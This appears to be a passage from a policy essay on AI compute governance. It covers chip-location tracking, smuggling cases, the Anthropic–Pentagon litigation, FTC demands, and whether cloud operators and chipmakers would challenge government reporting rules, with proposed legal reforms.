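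Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they did not have "kill switches" and should not. He argued that a hidden control would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack, and that good security means removing single points of failure. Some supporters of chip controls had compared them to the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replied that a phone's owner chooses to use that feature, whereas nobody could opt out of a control built into the hardware.

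He also cited the Clipper chip, as did the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The US government promoted this telephone encryption chip, which had built-in access for investigators, in the early 1990s. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The center links its objection to its earlier comments on Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, the law behind the notice to Apple.

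The comparison with Clipper is a strong argument against remote shut-off, because a flaw in such a control could let an attacker disable hospitals' or banks' computers along with a smuggler's. It is a weaker argument against timed signals. Clipper gave officials a way to read people's conversations, but a landmark server detects only that a certain chip answered and how quickly. Any software that responds to outside messages still gives attackers something new to probe, but a data centre's operator already accepts that kind of risk from its ordinary monitoring tools.

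The industry also objected on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which he admitted he had nothing in writing to support. His account is easy to believe, because Nvidia was by then giving customers software that did something similar. But software that works for willing customers falls short of a system that can resist a determined smuggler, and the association could fairly have limited its doubts to whether tracking would resist smugglers.

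AMD and Intel seem to have left most of the public argument to the association. It also feared that the bill would hurt exports, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Three firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, however, argued to Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The firms develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the law.

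### The smuggling cases

The supporters' best evidence is the large scale of smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men connected with Super Micro over the alleged illegal transfer of $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers and showed them to inspectors in place of the real ones, which had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

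In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

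A dummy server cannot sign a random number, so timed signals would probably have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme. A regular audit might not have, yet it would be enough under the committee's text. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an alternative that needs no new technology in the chip. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip was in another country would find it hard to meet that deadline, though staff would have to check for swapped labels.

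Supporters also answer the privacy objection by pointing out how little a location check needs to reveal. Senator Elizabeth Warren said officials should be able to "tell what country" a chip goes to. A landmark server could do this by reporting only whether a chip had passed, without any information about the customer's work. This is a good answer to the fear that a location check would expose a company's models, but it describes only one possible design. The bill as introduced would have let Commerce record each chip's location and end user, not just its country, and a system built for coarse checks could collect finer data later.

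### Nvidia builds its own tracker

Nvidia had meanwhile developed the capability itself. In December 2025 it announced optional software that could show data-centre customers where their chips were, and repeated that there was no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. In May 2026 the company released the service, Fleet Intelligence, more widely and for free. The service monitors the health of customers' chips, checks their integrity and estimates their location partly from communication delays.

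On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that BIS uses the service's records in audits. In the announcement, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold to data centres.

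Reber's distinction between an optional feature and a built-in control no longer protects these customers, because they can refuse only by giving up new Nvidia chips, which few neoclouds could do. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, complained that the new US export rules put honest customers through another layer of checks. But in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said that if adopting the software would help get his customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

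Once Nvidia holds location records through the voluntary system, officials can ask for them and no longer have to make the company build anything. Under the third-party doctrine, the neocloud would have little constitutional claim to keep those records private. Apple avoided Nvidia's position by designing a setting that left it without the keys, while Nvidia has moved towards knowing more about its customers.

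### Lobbying instead of litigation

No chipmaker is publicly known to have sued over a duty to track its chips. Chipmakers had nothing to challenge in court while the duty was only a bill, so the absence of a lawsuit shows little about whether Nvidia would bring one. Nvidia opposed the duty by lobbying, which may have had some effect. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the deadline doubled, and a requirement for location verification became a choice of mechanisms. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the association, lengthened the deadlines, but legislators may also have doubted the technology themselves.

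In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a different measure on chip exports removed from the defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. No provider achieved as much in the surveillance court. But lobbying produces no ruling that another company can cite, and Congress can later reverse the result, as it seemed about to do.

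If the bill passes, a chipmaker could still contest how Commerce carries it out. The closest American precedent concerns telephone companies. A 1994 law required them to design their networks to allow wiretaps, and the Federal Communications Commission later specified the capabilities they had to build. Industry associations and privacy groups sued. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out four of the required features because the commission had not properly explained them or dealt with their cost and effect on privacy. The court upheld a requirement to report which antenna a mobile phone was using. Two years later the commission reinstated all four features with a fuller explanation.

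That case shows that companies can challenge a duty to build as well as a duty to hand over data, even if the win doesn't last. But the companies won by attacking the agency's reasoning, and the export-control exemption would probably stop a court from reviewing Commerce's. A chipmaker could argue instead that Commerce had plainly exceeded the new law, but that would be hard to show when the law let the department choose among several mechanisms.

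A constitutional claim would not be much easier. In 2016 Apple resisted an American court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It argued mainly that no statute authorised the order, and also that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case before the court ruled on either point. Nvidia could not use Apple's main argument against an express statute. It could still make the speech argument, but it has already written most of the code.

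## Whether cloud operators and chipmakers would have reason to object

Legal scholars began to describe technology companies as a check on surveillance after Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein (2018) argued that earlier writers had overlooked companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which stand between officials and the people they want to watch. These companies can limit what officials do because officials need their cooperation. He described three methods: insisting on proper procedure and going to court, designing products so that the company cannot help, and campaigning for different laws. Yahoo used the first method, Apple used the second with its encryption setting, and Nvidia used the third when it lobbied against chip tracking.

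On this account, a company matters mainly because its objection gives a judge a dispute to decide and Congress a reason to look at the law. The unnamed provider's 2022 case fits well, since it led to two rulings and then a new statute, although the statute did not limit the surveillance. Rozenshtein was less comfortable with the second method, redesigning products, and devoted part of the article to curbing it. A company that uses this method decides by itself how much surveillance is possible, instead of leaving the decision to a court as it would by suing.

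Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, made a similar argument about secret government action. She thought the usual checks on it (congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers) were all weak. Technology companies, American states and foreign allies could add to them because they know a great deal about the targets and sometimes control the systems involved. They also have their own reasons to want officials to act accurately and lawfully, and unlike leakers they can object without revealing secrets. But Deeks added that these outsiders can restrain officials only while officials need their cooperation.

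There are two good reasons to doubt that companies can stand in for citizens. First, a company that sues can ask only whether the law allows a demand, so it has no remedy for a harmful demand that is legal. In *The New Writs of Assistance*, Samuel (2018) argued that compelled help is dangerous even when officials obey the law, because it lets a government learn almost anything about anyone, and he treated refusals by companies as one possible answer. Second, companies have had a conflict of interest in most of the cases. They object when objecting suits them, and their customers have no say in the decision.

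These scholars wrote mainly about companies that hold ordinary people's messages. The customers covered by compute reporting are mostly businesses, some of them bigger and better advised than the cloud operator they rent from. This difference strengthens some of the motives for objecting and weakens others.

### What a compute company could gain by objecting

The trade associations that commented on the January 2024 proposal relied heavily on the argument that it would cost them foreign customers' trust. The fear is reasonable, but it gives companies more reason to lobby than to sue. If a rule covers every American operator, a manufacturer in Frankfurt that wants to avoid it has to switch to a European operator, and it hardly matters to the manufacturer which American company went to court. All the operators would benefit from a win, so each would prefer that another paid for the lawsuit.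 A company might earn some loyalty by fighting alone and in public, but only if it is legally free to disclose the challenge.

Trade secrets are a stronger motive when a report describes the operator's own business. A rival that saw a list of the clusters a company plans to build over the next six months would know where the company will have capacity and how much. In the Airbnb case, Judge Engelmayer accepted that platforms had a real interest in keeping such records private. Officials promise confidentiality, so the company fears a leak, or perhaps that an official will later take a job with a competitor.

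Compliance cost is a weaker reason to object than companies tend to suggest, at least for rules that only require reports on a few enormous projects. The Commerce Department estimated that its September 2024 proposal would take each company about 333 hours a year. Checking the identity of every customer would cost far more.

The last motive to object is pressure from the largest customers. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a week later it agreed to buy $38 billion of Amazon's. Customers that large, unlike small ones, can insist on a contract that requires the operator to warn them of any government demand it can legally disclose and to contest demands that seem unlawful. But a large developer that already reports its own training runs, as the European Union requires, loses little when the operator reports the same figures. The operator's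 report is most useful for checking developers that under-report, and those developers would most want the operator to object.

### What it could lose

The US government is an important customer of the largest cloud operators. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Losing a share of that work would cost an operator more than it could plausibly save on paperwork by objecting.

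Export licences give officials more direct influence. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that would have received the reports under both 2024 proposals, also issues the licences. An operator that sued the bureau over customer reports in January 2027 might also have a licence application pending there, because the new remote-access rule gives some operators until 17 February to obtain one. The company's lawyers would raise this problem even if nobody at the bureau made a threat.

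Chipmakers depend on licences even more. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China in return for permission to sell them there. The same month the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, paid for largely with subsidies it had already awarded the company. It took no seat on Intel's board, but directors would hesitate to sue one of the company's largest shareholders. The Chinese state has even more influence over its state-owned telecom companies, which also run cloud services.

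Immunity matters less to a cloud operator deciding whether to object than it did to telephone and email companies under Section 702. Customers who rent chips from the operator usually sign contracts allowing it to disclose whatever the law requires, so it is fairly well protected even without immunity and has little need to ask a judge whether a demand is valid.

### Operators that build AI themselves

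Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and develop their own AI models. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and rent chips to it while competing with it. An operator in this position has its own secrets and its customers' secrets to protect, and has no commercial reason to value them equally.

The two can even conflict. The January 2024 proposal required operators to estimate the size of a foreign customer's training run, which would mean studying the work of a possible competitor. An operator could say it had no choice. Its billing records already show much of the information it would need, but a legal duty would weaken a customer's contractual right to be left alone.

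The easiest compromise for such an operator would be a rule that drops the questions about its own clusters and keeps those about its customers. Airbnb's settlement with New York City came close to this. A customer can therefore gauge whether its operator will fight for it by checking whose information the report contains, since the operator is likely to resist most when the information is its own.

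### A large operator and a small one

An invented example shows how these motives combine. Suppose a published rule makes operators check every customer's identity and report large training runs. Each check costs $20, and each operator also pays a fixed amount every year for staff, software and legal advice. A lawsuit costs $3 million including an appeal and has a 30 per cent chance of success. A win saves three years of compliance costs, after which the agency issues a better version of the rule. Operators comply during the case.

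| | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Customers to check each year | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Fixed yearly cost | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Yearly cost of checks | $20 million | $40,000 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 0.025% | 1.08% |
| Expected saving from suing (30% of three years' costs) | $22.5 million | $486,000 |
| Expected result after legal fees | Gain of $19.5 million | Loss of about $2.5 million |

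As a share of revenue, the rule costs the small operator about 43 times as much as the large one, but only the large one can justify a lawsuit on these numbers.

The large operator's expected gain from suing could easily disappear, though. Small rivals that have to raise their prices will lose some customers. If this brings the large operator an extra $15 million in profit a year, it would lose that profit by winning in court, and its expected gain from suing falls to $6 million. If it also earns $600 million a year in profit from government work, a 2 per cent chance that suing would cost it half of that profit for one year is enough to cancel the remaining gain.

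Small operators can make a lawsuit more worthwhile by splitting the cost. If 50 of them paid $60,000 each towards one lawsuit, each could expect to gain $426,000. An association could also bring the case in its own name, so an angry official would have no single company to punish. Sharing the cost only works for a published rule, because a company that receives a secret order cannot ask its competitors to help pay for a challenge.

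Whether cloud operators and chipmakers would have reason to object depends mostly on how likely retaliation is, which nobody can estimate well. The best recent evidence is a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, though it concerned contract terms rather than a demand for records.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

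On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. BIS had relied on the same Act for its September 2024 proposal on reporting compute.

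After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Amazon and Google are military contractors, so on a literal reading they would have had to stop renting Anthropic the chips it runs on. It seems that officials can try to use their contracts with a cloud operator to make it act against a customer.

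Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, that they had denied it a fair chance to respond, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with it. Much of her evidence came from the officials' own documents. In a memorandum justifying the designation, one official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official emailed the company about the contract and wrote "we are very close here".

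The company did worse in Washington, where it challenged the designation under the second statute. On 8 April, in its *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's decision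 "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

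### What the dispute cost

Anthropic's finance staff feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the contract in dispute. The forecast helped the company's case and assumed that no court would intervene, so it is probably near the upper end of the likely losses. But some of the damage came quickly. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

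In the invented example, the large operator worried only about its government work. Anthropic's experience suggests that such an operator could also lose private customers who want to protect their own relations with the government.

Winning in one court didn't restore the military's business either. MeriTalk reports that the department had replaced about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems by June. OpenAI had made its own agreement with the department soon after the dispute began. After Lin's August ruling, a senior official announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. However, TechSpot notes that other agencies kept using the company's products, and that a separate agreement in June allowed it to release two new models after a shutdown over security concerns.

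Deeks's condition explains much of this. The Pentagon could buy AI from another company, so Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do. Officials could not turn to another company in the same way if a cloud operator held the only records of a customer's training run. But they can usually compel a company to hand over records, and they can still easily move their ordinary cloud business to a competitor. An operator that went to court could therefore lose that business.

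An operator contesting a reporting rule might fare better than Anthropic. Lin traced the punishment to the company's public criticism, and a dry argument about an agency's powers is less likely to provoke a president. The First Amendment also protects the right to sue, so her reasoning should cover a company that officials punish for suing, at least until a higher court rules otherwise. An operator that sued openly could also hope for the kind of support Anthropic received. The Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from civil liberties groups, retired officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, and Rozenshtein himself. SIIA and CCIA, two of the associations that had objected to the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, also joined a brief.

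### The trade commission's demands

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives.

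Contesting such a demand carries little immediate risk. A recipient normally has 20 days to petition the commission to cancel or narrow it, and does not have to comply with the disputed part until the commission answers. If the commission refuses, it still has to ask a court to enforce the demand, so a neutral court rules before the company faces any penalty.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have filed a petition. OpenAI said, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models, and had told prospective investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. The lack of a known petition is stronger evidence that none was filed than it was with surveillance directives, because the FTC ordinarily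 publishes petitions. But FTC staff can extend deadlines and narrow a demand in private talks, so the companies may have resisted in ways outsiders cannot see, as Sprint did over call records.

Anthropic went to court to defend restrictions it considered essential to its purpose, against measures that threatened billions in revenue. It apparently did not do so over the FTC's long request for documents. The FTC's demands concerned the companies' own conduct, which gave them more reason to object than a request about a customer would. If they did not think those demands worth a petition, a cloud operator seems unlikely to file one over a form describing a customer's training run. Two companies in two months are a small sample, and a company preparing to sell shares has special reasons to avoid another fight. But the behaviour is consistent with the telephone companies' long silence and with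 the industry's preference for comments and lobbying over lawsuits.

### Rules that would change the incentives

Legislators who wanted compute companies to act as a check could change the burden of objecting and who may object. Six changes would address different obstacles.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express right to assert customers' interests | Courts usually let a company rely only on its own rights | Small | None |
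| Stay during review | The company has to hand over data before a ruling | Large if review is slow | None |
| Notice to customers | Customers cannot contest a report they do not know about | Moderate, if customers sue | Large if the customer is a suspect |
| Security-cleared counsel | The company cannot answer evidence it may not read | Months, if a lawyer needs a new clearance | Some |
| Costs for reasonable challenges | Small companies cannot afford to sue | Small, but more cases | None |
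| Independent challenger | The company may not want to object | Moderate | Some |

The first and simplest change would be for Congress to copy the words that let Yahoo argue on its customers' behalf. That would not be enough, because a business customer has only a weak constitutional claim over records that its operator holds. A compute law should therefore also name the interests that a company may raise, such as the customer's trade secrets. Even then, the right would help only the customers of a company that wants to use it.

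A stay is the most valuable change for the company and the most troublesome for officials. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the operator must report it on day 15. If the operator objects that day, and a stay holds while a judge takes 30 days and an appeal takes another 60, officials will see the report on day 105, after the model is finished. Letting judges decide whether to grant a stay may not help companies much, since the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic one largely because the country was at war. It would be better for the operator to file the report with the court on time, under seal. The judge could release it to officials after the ruling, or immediately if they showed an urgent danger.

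Notifying customers about a report gives an operator more reason to challenge it, because the operator has to be ready to explain to them why it didn't object. When a published threshold triggers the report, notice reveals nothing secret. But when officials suspect a customer of building something dangerous or of acting for a sanctioned company, notice could prompt the customer to move its work or split it between operators. In those cases, a judge could delay the notice, perhaps for 90 days at a time, and require officials to justify each extension.

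A right to cleared counsel would have to include access to the evidence, since Yahoo's lawyers had clearance and still did not get access. Clearances can also be slow. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that allowed it to support classified work. Clearing a whole company takes longer than clearing one lawyer, but even a few months would be longer than most training runs. To avoid this delay, a court could keep a list of lawyers who already hold clearances and let small companies choose from it.

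Federal law already allows some small businesses to recover legal fees from the government, but only if they win and the government's position was not substantially justified. A company with a sensible argument about an unclear law would often get nothing. If the government paid for reasonable challenges whatever the outcome, the small operator in the example could expect to gain $486,000 from suing alone instead of losing about $2.5 million. Lawyers might then present weak challenges as reasonable, so a legislature would need to cap the fees and let the judge decide which cases qualify.

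An independent challenger would be a public official with the power to bring cases. The surveillance court's outside advisers do only part of this job. A challenger for compute reporting could receive a copy of every unusual demand and contest the doubtful ones. The challenger would have no export licence to lose and no rival to disadvantage, but would know less than the operator about the operator's systems, so the law would have to let the challenger question the operator. A hostile government could also cut the challenger's budget or leave the post vacant. Still, this change would do more than the others for customers whose operator sees nothing to gain from a challenge. It also answers Deeks's condition, because it would work even if officials needed no one's goodwill.

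### When a challenge delays justified oversight

Making challenges easier could also harm the public. The people a dangerous model could hurt may have more to lose from a delayed report than the operator or its customer. An operator with a client worth tens of billions of dollars has a strong reason to find legal objections for that client, and a stay would let the client finish training before officials learned of it. The FTC's inquiry concerns safety incidents that have already happened, and a company that delayed such an inquiry for a year could keep selling the product during that time.

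The America First Policy Institute also raised a democratic objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its statement on the dispute over Claude. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This objection is weaker against a lawsuit, because a company that contests a reporting rule can only ask a judge to apply limits that a legislature or constitution has already set. Anthropic, by contrast, set a limit by itself when it refused, as Apple did with its encryption setting, though the Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere.

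A selfish motive also doesn't make a legal argument wrong. Airbnb sued to protect its bookings, and the judge still found serious faults in New York's ordinance. But the motive can affect how long a case lasts and how it ends. A commercial challenger may prefer a long case, and may settle as soon as its own information is safe. Short deadlines would limit delay. If the company drops out, a judge could let affected customers or the independent challenger continue the case, as the British campaign groups did when Apple's first claim ended.

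The case for making officials wait also depends on what they ask for. A report that a customer is using 30,000 chips for 100 days reveals little about anyone's private life and loses much of its safety value if it arrives late, so the operator could reasonably report first and object afterwards. A demand for the names and login records of every foreign customer is far more intrusive, and a month's delay would seldom matter, so it is a better candidate for an automatic stay.
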